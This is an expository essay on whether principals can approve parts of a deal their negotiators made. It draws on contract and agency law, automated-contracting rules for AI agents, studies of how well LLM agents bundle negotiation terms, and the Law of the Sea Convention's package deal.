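Contract law produces much the same result. An acceptance must match the offer to form a contract, so a person who accepts an offer with changes has rejected it and made a counter-offer. This rule appears in article 19 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980), which governs many sales between businesses in different countries.

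The employee in the earlier example, who accepts the higher salary but strikes out the clause against working for competitors, therefore has no contract yet. The employer can refuse the new version or accept it, either by saying so or by starting to pay the new salary on those terms.

By crossing out the clause, the employee also rejects the original offer. If the employer has since found someone cheaper, the employee can no longer claim the salary by agreeing to the clause after all. A state that makes a reservation is safer, because it can still withdraw the reservation and accept the original clause.

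Article 19 makes an exception for small changes. A reply that does not materially alter the offer counts as an acceptance, and its changes become part of the contract, unless the offeror objects without undue delay. A buyer who accepts an offer of machine parts but asks for a second copy of the invoice probably has a contract. The offeror's silence counts as consent, as a state's does with treaty reservations, but the offeror has far less time to object.

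The exception is narrow, however. Article 19 lists changes that count as material, including those to price, payment, quality, quantity, delivery, liability and the settlement of disputes. That list covers most terms that a principal would care enough to refuse. A state may usually exclude a treaty's clause on disputes and still become a party, but under sales law a trader who accepts everything except the arbitration clause has made a counter-offer.

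### What the negotiator had authority to do

A principal can make a counter-offer only if the negotiator has not already accepted on the principal's behalf. If the employee authorized the negotiator to conclude the deal, the contract binds the employee as soon as the negotiator agrees. Crossing out the clause afterwards is only a request to amend the contract, and going to work for a competitor would be a breach. The contract also binds the employee if they led the employer to believe that the negotiator had this authority, which lawyers call apparent authority.

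If the negotiator instead told the employer that the deal was subject to the employee's approval, neither side has a contract, and the employee can accept the deal, refuse it or make a counter-offer. A treaty that calls for ratification works the same way, so the Senate could still ask for a change after Jay had signed.

Sometimes a negotiator agrees to a deal without real or apparent authority. The deal does not bind the employee, but agency law lets the employee adopt it afterwards. Agency law calls this ratification, using the word in a narrower sense than treaty law does. The principal approves something the agent had no right to do, and the law then treats the agent as having had authority from the start. An employee who ratifies the deal has to accept the clause along with the salary.

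### The rule against partial ratification

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, states in section 4.07 that a ratification has no effect unless it covers an entire act, contract or other single transaction.

The Arkansas Supreme Court had applied the same idea in *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914). Gavin, who wrote advertisements for the Froug firm, signed a contract with Outcault that he had no authority to sign. It was for a regular supply of advertising cuts, the blocks used to print illustrations. When the bills arrived, Gavin told his employer that the firm had to pay only for the cuts it used. The firm used some cuts, paid for those, and offered to return the rest when Outcault demanded the balance.

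The court made the firm pay in full. The firm could have repudiated the contract when it learned of it, but it could not approve one part and repudiate another. The judges quoted a legal encyclopedia, which said of the principal that "with the benefits, he must take the burdens". The firm had ratified the whole contract by continuing to use the cuts.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains the rule in *Ratification* as a compromise between consent and fairness. If only the principal's consent mattered, principals could approve whichever parts they liked, but the other side would then have a contract whose terms it had never accepted. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. The principal can watch the market and decide later, while the other party believes it has a deal and may be turning down alternatives. A right to ratify in part would increase this advantage,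 since the principal could keep whatever had become attractive and drop the rest.

For the same reason, a principal cannot adopt a contract while disowning how the agent obtained it. If the employee's negotiator won the higher salary by inventing a rival job offer, the employee takes on the legal consequences of that lie by ratifying the contract.

Dutch law is less strict. It may require the other party to accept a partial ratification where this is consistent with that party's duty to limit its own losses. The other party can then claim the value of the missing part from the agent, but this protects it only if the agent can be found and has money.

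Many systems also limit how long the principal can keep the other party waiting. In the United States, the other party may withdraw before the principal ratifies, whereas in England a later ratification overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the other party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal, while the treaty rule on reservations treats silence as acceptance.

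### How much the principal has to know

Ratification also depends on knowledge. Under section 4.06 of the *Restatement*, a principal who ratified without knowing the material facts, and without realizing that they didn't know them, may disown the ratification. DeMott uses the American case of *Siener v. Zeff* (2008) to show how specific consent has to be. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The opposing insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court would not infer ratification without further inquiry into the facts, since nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the money would approve the settlement.

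The protection does not extend to someone who chooses not to check the terms. In *Froug*, the firm argued that Gavin had misinformed it about the terms. The court answered that the firm knew a contract existed and could easily have asked for a copy, as it eventually did. Outcault was not responsible for what Gavin told his own employer, so the firm had to bear the loss from Gavin's deception or error.

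This rule is sensible for a short contract that a manager could read in a few minutes. It is harsher on people who hire a negotiator because they lack the time or skill to read the terms. Like Gavin, an AI agent that explains a finished deal to its principal both made the bargain and provides the only account of it. A principal who approves the deal based on a wrong summary, with the full text one click away, would have trouble distinguishing their case from Froug's.

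### When the negotiator is software

These agency rules do not apply directly to an AI agent, because traditional agency law does not recognize software as an agent. The comments to the *Restatement* treat a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Software cannot owe duties or be held liable for exceeding its authority, so the law treats people who negotiate through it as negotiating for themselves.

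The UN Commission on International Trade Law took the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The official guide, published by UNCITRAL (2025), describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but the UN General Assembly has recommended this one to all states. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a newer Commonwealth text aims to make this and similar UN models easier to adopt.

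Article 5 of the model law prevents a court from holding a contract invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 determines who is legally responsible for the system's output as a party to the contract. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the output. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A user may still have a claim against the software provider, separate from the contract.

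This leaves users with less protection than people who employ human negotiators. If a human agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, the principal can reject the whole deal. A user whose software exceeds a private $100 spending limit is generally bound by the deal unless they can find a legal ground for escaping it, such as the ordinary rules on mistake.

Article 8, which states can leave out when they enact the model law, offers one such ground. The other party may not rely on a system's output if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL notes that a court could use this article to deny that a contract exists or that it includes particular terms.

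The second use comes close to partial approval. Suppose an employee's AI agent accepts a clause that bans the employee from the whole industry for twenty years, and the employer realizes that this must be a malfunction. The employee might get rid of the clause and keep the job. An ordinary one-year restriction would stay in the contract, however much the employee disliked it, because it would not alert the employer to a malfunction. Article 8 stops people from exploiting obvious errors, but it gives the user no right to choose among the terms. It would not have helped the participant in Anthropic's marketplace trial whose agent bought the same snowboard he already owned, since the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

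It is harder to say what the other party "knew" if software represented it too. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a machine acts without human review. Some suggested looking at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, but the drafters left the question to judges.

Agency law still matters when a person uses software on someone else's behalf, and UNCITRAL says that article 7 is not meant to displace it. If Gavin had used an AI system to negotiate the advertising contract, the system's acts would count as his. A court would ask whether he had authority to bind the firm. If he did not, the firm could ratify the whole contract or none of it.

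Users who want to approve an agreement before it binds them therefore have to tell the other side. The model law allows the parties to set conditions for automated dealings in a framework contract or to accept a trading platform's rules. The contract or rules could provide that an AI agent's agreement is only a proposal until its principal confirms it. The agent could also state this in its first message. A mandate that only the user and the software provider have seen, like the signed document Anthropic has reportedly considered, does not give the other side notice. A principal who strikes out a term is making a counter-offer if the other side had notice, but is otherwise asking to change an existing contract.

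## Terms traded against one another

A buyer and a seller could avoid the rule on counter-offers by agreeing in advance that each may strike out any term it dislikes from the deal their agents negotiate, and that the rest will bind them both. This would give them much the same freedom that reservations give states. Whether the remaining deal would be worth having depends on how the terms relate to one another.

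### Three kinds of term

A bakery supplies a café with bread, and their AI agents negotiate a new contract. The café promises to pay on delivery instead of sixty days later, and in exchange the bakery promises to deliver before six in the morning. These are traded terms because each was given in return for the other. Either would work alone, since a café can pay on delivery for bread that arrives at nine, but this café gave up its sixty days of credit only because the bakery agreed to deliver early.

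The café is empty before six, so it also promises to give the driver a key. The key and the early delivery are dependent terms, because one does not work without the other. The agents may not have haggled over the key.

The bakery also agrees to list the café on its website. The listing costs the bakery nothing, the café gave up nothing to get it, and no other term depends on it. The term is therefore separable, meaning the parties can drop it without changing what the rest of the agreement is worth to either of them.

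People can usually find dependent terms by reading the contract and imagining a working day under it. Traded terms are harder to find because a contract need not record which concession was made in exchange for which. Prompt payment costs the café the same whether or not the bread comes early, but if the bread comes late, the café gets nothing in return for paying promptly.

### What a free right to strike does to a trade

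Suppose prompt payment (term X) is worth 100 to the bakery and costs the café 50, while early delivery (term Y) is worth 100 to the café and costs the bakery 50. With both terms in the contract, each side gains 50 compared with no deal, which counts as 0.

If each side could remove any term it liked, the bakery would want to drop early delivery and the café would want to drop prompt payment.

| | Café keeps prompt payment | Café strikes prompt payment |
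|---|---|---|
| Bakery keeps early delivery | Bakery 50, café 50 | Bakery −50, café 100 |
| Bakery strikes early delivery | Bakery 100, café −50 | Bakery 0, café 0 |

If the café keeps prompt payment, the bakery gets 50 by keeping early delivery and 100 by striking it. If the café strikes prompt payment, the bakery loses 50 by keeping early delivery and breaks even by striking it. Early delivery costs the bakery 50, so striking it leaves the bakery 50 better off in both cases. The café has the same reason to strike prompt payment, so both strike, and each gets nothing instead of the 50 it would have gained from the full deal.

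Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by striking a term, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had struck one. The same pattern arises with other numbers whenever a term burdens one side less than it benefits the other, because the burdened side gains less by striking the term than the other side loses.

Letting one side decide first does not help. If the bakery goes first and keeps early delivery, the café can strike prompt payment and end up with 100 instead of 50. The bakery can foresee this, so it strikes early delivery. A bakery that hopes to supply the café for years might keep the term, but AI agents will also make many one-time deals between strangers.

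The treaty rule of reciprocity does not help either. It would release the café from the same duty that the bakery struck out, but the café never had to deliver bread, so the bakery would lose nothing.

The right to strike individual terms would probably do damage before anyone used it. Agents who knew their principals had this right would see no point in conceding anything in exchange for a promise the other side could delete. They would agree only on terms that neither side had a reason to remove.

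The website listing is such a term. Suppose the café gains 60 from the whole contract, including 10 from the listing. If the bakery later strikes the listing because it finds its website too crowded, the café still gains 50. Early delivery and prompt payment are worth what they were before, and the bakery gains no advantage over the café in the main exchange.

When terms depend on one another, the risk is more that a party will strike one by mistake than that it will be tempted to. Suppose the café's owner doesn't want a stranger in the shop at night and strikes the term that gives the driver a key. The driver can no longer leave the bread inside, so the café loses the 100 that early delivery was worth, but it still has to pay promptly and ends up at −50. If the locked door excuses the bakery from delivering early, the bakery ends up with 100 without having struck anything.

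### Why negotiators bundle terms

Even with a right to strike terms, both sides would keep the whole trade if each term benefited both of them on its own. The bakery could pay the café 75 for prompt payment, and the café could pay the bakery 75 for early delivery. Each term, with its payment, would then be worth 25 to each side, so neither would want to strike one. The two payments cancel out, so each side still gains 50 overall. If negotiators could always set prices like this, principals could safely approve most agreements term by term.

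Pricing every term is difficult because each side knows what a term is worth to itself but not to the other, and each has a reason to exaggerate. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) use the example of a semiconductor company negotiating with its suppliers over a technology license, which offers large gains, and maintenance services, which offer small ones. If they bargain over the two separately, economic theory predicts that they will agree on the license but not on maintenance, because exaggeration can easily exceed a small gain. Negotiating a single price for both can save the maintenance deal.

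Bundling also lets negotiators trade across issues, so each side can concede on issues it cares less about in return for gains on those it cares about more. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, worked out how much this benefits software agents that calculate perfectly. In their model, two agents divide several "pies", one for each issue, and may value the same pie differently. The agents take turns making offers, the pies shrink after every round, and both agents get nothing if they reach a deadline without a deal.

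The agents can negotiate all issues as a package and accept or reject each offer as a whole, negotiate groups of issues at the same time but independently, or settle the groups one after another. Fatima and colleagues conclude that the package procedure is best for both agents, however the issues are grouped. It also produces a Pareto-efficient deal, which the other two procedures may not do. A deal is Pareto-efficient if it cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off.

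The package does better because an agent can choose which issues to concede. The agent first works backwards from the deadline to calculate the total value the other agent could secure by refusing and waiting. It has to offer that much, and it starts with the concession where it gives up the least for each unit the other agent gains. When the bakery delivers early, it gives up 50 to provide the café with 100, or 0.5 for each unit the café gains. An agent that has to settle each issue separately cannot choose among concessions in this way.

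In a numerical example from the paper, two agents have two rounds to divide three issues, each treated as a pie that shrinks by half after the first round. Agent *a* values the issues at 1, 2 and 3, while agent *b* values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If they negotiate the third issue separately from the other two, they split it in half, although *a* values it twelve times as much as *b* does. The totals are then 3.75 for *a* and 0.875 for *b*. In a package, *a* keeps the whole third issue and compensates *b* with a little more of the first, which raises *a*'s total to 5.125 and leaves *b*'s at 0.875.

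In this example the package makes the deal efficient, but all of the added value goes to the agent that made the first offer. The theorem guarantees only that neither side does worse under the package procedure, not that both gain. A principal in *b*'s position could not tell from the deal's efficiency whether its agent had gained anything from bundling.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

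- The value of a deal to each agent is a simple weighted sum of its shares of the issues.
- Both agents know the deadline and lose value to delay at the same rate.
- Both can work out the best offer for every round.
- An agent that receives a package can only accept or reject all of it.

Fatima and colleagues extend the result to agents that are unsure of each other's priorities, provided they know the possible priorities and how likely each one is. They also cover issues whose value depends on how other issues turn out, but only when that dependence is linear. The café's key is not a linear case, because the early delivery is worth nothing without it. When values are nonlinear, agents can usually only approximate the best package, and Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be inefficient.

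Other models give different results in some settings. Bac and Raff, whose work Fatima and colleagues discuss, studied a negotiation without a deadline in which one side does not know how patient the other is. They found that settling issues one at a time can be the better procedure under certain conditions.

These comparisons of how agents reach a deal leave out the possibility of accepting part of an offer. *Selective acceptance and inefficiency in a two-issue complete information bargaining game* (Weinberger, 2000) includes it in a model where two parties take turns making offers on two issues and can settle one while they continue to bargain over the other. As the title indicates, the analysis connects this rule with inefficient outcomes, even though each party knows everything about the other. The rule closely resembles partial approval, except that a party who refuses a term continues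 to negotiate it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Bochet and colleagues tested bundling on people because human negotiators do not reason backwards from a deadline. Pairs bargained through computers over three items and could make, accept or reject price offers at any time. On average, only half of the items were worth trading, and the pairs had to find out which. Some pairs could make an offer on any combination of items, while others could make offers on only one item at a time.

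The researchers also varied what the subjects knew. Some knew neither the total gain available nor which items produced it, some knew only the total, and some knew both. Among pairs who knew only the total, those who could bundle items did almost as well as pairs who knew both, while those who had to bargain item by item did about as poorly as pairs who knew neither. Without bundling, telling people the total even reduced the number of agreements.

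Bundling did not remove every obstacle. When there was a lot to gain, better-informed subjects argued more about what split was fair and took greater risks by holding out. Some lost the deal as a result.

The subjects also tended to start with offers on single items and turn to bundles only later. Bochet and colleagues advise against this, because settling the easy issues early leaves less to trade when the hard ones come up. The same could happen if a principal approved the uncontroversial terms of a draft agreement and sent the agent back to negotiate the others, because the agent would then have nothing left to offer in return.

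Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, asked groups of three to agree on three issues, each with five possible settings. Groups that took the issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that discussed them as a package. Groups that combined a sequential agenda with majority voting did worst. A likely reason is that two members can then outvote the third on one issue without having to give that person something on another.

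This evidence is mixed. *Group negotiation*, an earlier study by the same three researchers (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988), found no support for their hypothesis that explicit agendas would lower a group's profits.

A package can also become too large for people to handle. *Structuring success* (2026) reports two experiments on negotiations with many issues. People reached better joint outcomes when they sorted the issues into smaller packages than when they discussed everything at once, partly because they judged the other side's interests more accurately. But the advantage appeared only if every small package stayed open until the final agreement. Negotiators who closed packages early lost the chance to trade issues in one package for issues in another.

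On balance, people benefit from trading across issues, as long as they can still adjust one concession when another changes. A right to strike terms lets one side withdraw a concession when the other side can no longer adjust anything.

### How good are the packages that AI agents make?

These are reasons against partial approval only to the extent that an AI-negotiated deal is a well-made package. If the agents conceded terms more or less at random, a principal who strikes one may not be undoing a trade.

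*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI agents make poor packages. In the study, language models from two unnamed families negotiated job offers and supplier contracts in 160 pairs. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, so the researchers could calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals. Two issues were suitable for trading because the two sides weighted them differently. The sides had directly opposed interests on a third issue and wanted the same thing on a fourth, while the fifth mattered little to either. Each agent saw only its own side's point values.

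The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the deals, or about one in the whole experiment, were Pareto-efficient. This test is very strict, since a deal fails if any change would help one side without hurting the other. The average loss is more informative. The deals gave up 20.5% of the available joint value, only slightly less than the 24.1% given up by a package drawn at random from those both sides would have accepted.

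The most surprising failures were on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. The agents had nothing to trade there and only had to notice that they agreed, but they missed the best setting in 76.6% of the deals, about as often as a random acceptable package would have. Dishonesty explains little of this, because agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost nearly as much value as agents free to mislead.

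Li and colleagues traced the problem to the way the models guess what the other side wants. They gave a model the transcript of a finished negotiation and a points table of its own, and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority. The model was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when the two conflicted. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model was partly reading its own preferences into it. An agent that makes this mistake in a live negotiation will overlook trades, because trades depend on the two sides wanting different things.

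*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses and names the models involved. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents settle a price along with terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so any added value has to come from the other terms.

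Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. No more than 8.2% of any model's negotiations ran out of time, but the agreements captured only part of the maximum joint gain, from an average of 57% for InternVL3 to 67% for Gemini. Claude came close to the maximum in 21.2% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, though Claude's efficient deals were often lopsided.

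Some of that shortfall comes from agents choosing the wrong partner, not from badly packaged terms. Many of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, and the benchmark compares each deal with the best one that any pair could have made, so an agent that deals with the wrong partner loses points even if its contract is perfect.

Other trials have produced much better packages. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from negotiation courses at a business school. In one, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a job offer with several terms, each knowing only their own preferences. The researchers had 23 pairs of trained MBA students do the exercise, then copies of the same model negotiate with each other. They ran the models with and without a scaffold, a set of extra steps in which the model keeps notes on what the other side seems to want and plans its next move.

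| Negotiators | Share of the maximum joint gain | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| MBA students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. Li and colleagues had found that agents were weak at considering what the other side wants, and the scaffold makes them do this. The gains suggest that many models can find good trades but do not look for them unless prompted.

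Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report similarly high figures from 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents closed a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before losses from delay. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and under the penalties Liang and Xu assigned to waiting, the delay used up another 21% to 34%.

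This was an easier test of packaging because the contract had only two terms and the instructions gave the agents the formulas for both sides' profits. But it tested basic competence more severely, and the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships.

Small models also tend to settle for whatever looks fair. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and the two agents favored different goods. Their combined value is at most 400, when each agent gets all of its favorite good, and an even split of both goods yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When pairs of Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout agents reached a deal, they averaged between 75%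 and 84% of the maximum, depending on the model and the rules, so many of them barely improved on the even split.

Model strength alone cannot explain why these results differ. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, yet it left more than a third of the gain unclaimed in AgenticPay, while GPT-5 left only 4% in the job negotiation. The tasks differ in the number of parties and in how much an agent has to discover about the others. The studies also measure loss differently. Liu and colleagues count only gains over having no deal, while Li and colleagues appear to count all the points in a deal, including those each side needed before it would agree. This makes their 20.5% loss look smaller than it would on Liu and colleagues' scale.

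A strong model with good instructions can probably already build a better package than trained students in a two-party negotiation. In messier settings, agents routinely miss a third or more of the possible gain. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested, so the best agents can now probably do at least as well as these figures, but the cheap ones that many people will use may do worse.

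### What a poor package means for the cost of unbundling

The parties lose less if a poor package collapses. Suppose the agents of the bakery and the café had found only half of the trade, with payment after thirty days instead of on delivery and bread at half past seven instead of six. If this halves every cost and benefit, each side gains 25 instead of 50, and a collapse would lose them 50 in total instead of 100.

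But both sides still have an incentive to strike out terms. The bakery still saves 25 by deleting its half of the bargain, whatever the café does, and the same is true for the café, so both still end up with nothing. Even a deal that is far from efficient can be much better than no deal. The agreements in AgenticPay were worth 57% to 67% of what they could have been, and the parties would lose all of that if the deals collapsed.

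Striking terms is also a poor way to fix the agents' mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents often chose a bad option for the one issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. If a recruiter and a candidate both want a June start and their agents have written September, deleting the term leaves them with no start date. They need to change it to June, and neither has any reason to refuse. A human who reads the draft term by term could be very useful for proposing such changes, rather than for striking terms.

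A contract that loses money for the principal is a different problem. The principal can solve it by refusing the whole contract, and doesn't need a right to keep some of the terms. If the café's agent agreed to prompt payment and got nothing in return, the café is at −50 and should refuse.

Partial approval would be safest if an agent could tell its principal which terms are separable. To do that, the agent has to know what each term was worth to the other side, and the models in *Mind or Message?* were bad at judging this. After negotiating, they correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but recognized the shared-interest issue only 36.9% of the time. They were almost as confident when they were wrong about the top priority as when they were right, so a principal could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to trust. An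 agent like this might tell the bakery that the early delivery is a minor courtesy it can safely drop. The café's agent would know that the delivery matters more than that, but it has no part in the bakery's decision.

Better agents would make fewer such mistakes, but their agreements would also contain fewer terms that a principal could safely drop. An agent that finds every worthwhile trade concedes little without getting something back, so more of the terms in its agreements are given in exchange for others. The pairs of GPT-5 agents that captured 96% of the joint gain probably wrote job offers in which a candidate could strike very little without taking back something the recruiter had made a concession to get.

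## Treaties that must be accepted whole

When negotiators have traded some terms for others, they can forbid partial approval in advance. Governments did this for the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and for the agreements that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The US Congress adopted a comparable rule for its votes on trade deals. None of these rules fully stopped governments and legislators from trying to keep the terms they liked and reject the rest.

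### What states traded in the Law of the Sea Convention

The conference that wrote the Convention lasted from 1973 to 1982 and covered nearly every use of the oceans. Many coastal states wanted control of the fish and oil off their shores. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their ships, submarines and aircraft to keep moving freely, especially through narrow straits. Developing countries wanted a share of the metals on the deep seabed, which lies beyond any state's territory. Only a few rich countries had the technology to mine those metals.

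Charney (1986) traces several of the resulting trades in *International Agreements and the Development of Customary International Law*. The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, described another in a closing speech that Lee (1983) quotes in *The Law of the Sea Convention and Third States*.

| What coastal and island states gained | What other states got in return |
|---|---|
| A territorial sea 12 nautical miles wide | Transit passage through straits |
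| Control of the waters between the islands of an archipelago | Passage through those waters |
| An economic zone reaching 200 miles from the coast | Many of the freedoms of the high seas within that zone |
| Rights to the continental shelf where it runs beyond 200 miles | A share of the revenue from that part of the shelf |

Transit passage mattered because the United States recognized territorial seas of only three miles. If every coastal state claimed twelve miles, many straits would lose the strip of open sea down the middle. Ships would then have only the older right of innocent passage, which does not cover aircraft and requires submarines to surface.

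Delegates also traded over seabed mining, which had no practical connection with the other issues. The Convention declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining there. The Authority would have its own mining company, and private miners would have to share their technology with that company. The Convention also limited how much metal anyone could produce from the seabed.

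### How the conference protected the package

In 1974 the delegates adopted a "Gentleman's Agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus. Bruce Harlow, a retired rear admiral who had been vice chairman of the American delegation, explained the effect in a letter to a law journal, *Correspondence* (1985). Delegates had fully negotiated the articles on navigation by 1977, but even those stayed open until the end, so no delegation could secure what it wanted there and then refuse to compromise on mining. The drawback, Harlow wrote, is that when states approve a text only as a whole, no one can tell how much support any single article has.

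Article 309 of the finished Convention forbids reservations except where another article expressly permits them. Article 310 still allows declarations, as long as they are not disguised reservations. Lee cites a warning by another scholar, McDorman, that allowing declarations would invite disguised reservations anyway, like the Swiss declaration on fair hearings.

The main built-in exceptions, in article 298, let a state refuse compulsory judgment of some disputes without changing its duties under the treaty. They cover disputes over sea boundaries and historic bays, military activities and some law enforcement, and matters that the UN Security Council is handling. A state that excludes boundary disputes may still have to go through conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report.

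China used article 298 in 2006 to exclude all these kinds of dispute. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, the arbitrators held that the exclusions did not cover most of it. They ruled in 2016 that China could not claim historic rights to fish and oil beyond the zones the Convention gave it. They cited the ban on reservations as one reason, arguing that states that had worked so hard to prevent exceptions could hardly have meant to allow such broad older claims. China rejects the ruling and still presses its claims at sea.

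### The American claim to most of the Convention

A ban on reservations binds only states that join. In 1981 the chief American negotiator, James Malone, told the Senate that a successful treaty had to be a package deal. In April 1982 the conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not sign, because of the mining rules.

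The administration then argued that the United States could claim an economic zone and free passage through straits without accepting the Seabed Authority. According to Malone, the parts of the Convention that did not concern seabed mining reflected customary law. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as binding, and it applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In March 1983 Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone and promised to respect other states' rights in their zones, as long as those states respected American rights.

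Caminos and Molitor (1985), in *Progressive Development of International Law and the Package Deal*, made the fullest case against letting non-parties claim rights under the Law of the Sea Convention. In a passage Harlow quotes, they called the Convention "an indivisible package of interrelated compromises". They argued that non-parties could keep using rights they already had under customary law but could not claim those the Convention had created, among which they counted transit passage. The conference record gives them some support, since Lee lists seven delegations, including Canada, Indonesia and the Soviet Union, that spoke against rights for non-parties in the final debate, and none that spoke in favor.

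In his letter replying to Caminos and Molitor, Harlow accepted that delegates had bargained over the Convention as a package. But he thought that once a treaty was in use, only functionally related provisions needed to stay together. For example, a state that claims the waters between its islands must let ships through them, but the rules on straits and seabed mining can be separated. He added that running two sets of navigation rules at once, one for members and one for outsiders, would be unworkable.

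Harlow would thus keep dependent terms together but allow traded terms to be separated. The resulting treaty would work in practice at sea, but it would be hard on whoever made the concession. A government that accepted foreign warships in its strait in return for a share in seabed mining would still have to accept the warships if the mining rules no longer applied.

Harlow's other argument is stronger. He pointed out that maritime powers had been exercising something very like transit passage for decades. On this view, the United States was keeping a right it already had, and the Convention merely recorded it.

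Charney, an American law professor, doubted this. In *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III* (Charney, 1983), he examined four arguments for an American right of transit and found none of them compelling:

- The United States could insist on three-mile territorial seas and keep the open water in the straits. Charney answered that it stood almost alone. Britain had won a judgment against Iceland's 50-mile fishing zone, and Iceland later excluded British boats from 200 miles.
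- Old custom already gave ships the right. But ships in very narrow straits had relied on innocent passage, and ships in wide ones had used the open sea. Only straits of intermediate width could prove the point, and little was known about practice there.
- The Convention had itself created a new custom. Charney thought its detailed exchange of rights and duties a poor basis for a general rule.
- The text grants passage to "all ships and aircraft", so outsiders might benefit from it as third parties. That would require proof that the members had intended this.

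Three years later Charney turned these doubts into a general test. Under this test, a treaty rule is less likely to become customary law if it serves particular national interests, if negotiators conceded it in exchange for something else, if it is tied to other provisions, or if it needs technical detail or an international body to work. He cited Caminos and Molitor with approval and thought much of the Convention failed the test.

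D'Amato, in *An Alternative to the Law of the Sea Convention*, took the opposite view, that any wish the members have to keep the treaty's rules for themselves is irrelevant to whether those rules become custom. Gamble and Frankowska (1984), in *The 1982 Convention and Customary Law of the Sea*, thought the question had no single answer for the whole text. They sorted its provisions into those that repeat old custom, those that record custom formed since 1958, and those that might shape custom later. The definition of the territorial sea, for instance, is nearly identical to the one in a 1958 treaty, and no bargain made in 1982 could stop a non-member from relying on it.

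D'Amato's position has held up better in practice. International courts now treat much of the Convention as custom, and American ships pass through the world's straits. But the risk remains. Charney warned that officials who never check a ship's nationality in quiet times might do so in a crisis. Iran, which borders the Strait of Hormuz, declared when it signed in 1982 that only members could claim transit passage.

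The continental shelf is the clearest case of a non-member claiming a treaty's benefit without the obligation attached to it. Koh had said that a non-member could not rely on the rule for wide shelves, because states with such shelves had obtained it in return for sharing revenue. In December 2023 the United States used that rule to announce the outer limits of a shelf covering about a million square kilometers beyond 200 miles. As a non-member, it has no treaty duty to share the revenue. Russia protested that the United States was applying the law selectively, but no court has ruled on this.

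### The 1994 renegotiation and the return of seabed mining

By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries. Britain and Germany had also declined to sign, so the Seabed Authority was about to open without several of the states that could fund it or whose companies could mine the seabed.

The members and the holdouts therefore renegotiated the mining rules. A July 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, required the Authority's own company to start operating through joint ventures, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Any state that has ratified the Convention since then has also accepted the new rules, so states must again accept the package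 as a whole.

Most industrialized countries then joined. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. The United States obtained most of the changes it wanted and still did not accept the package. Although Article 309 had prevented members from dropping individual mining rules, a large state could still stay out of the treaty until the others rewrote them.

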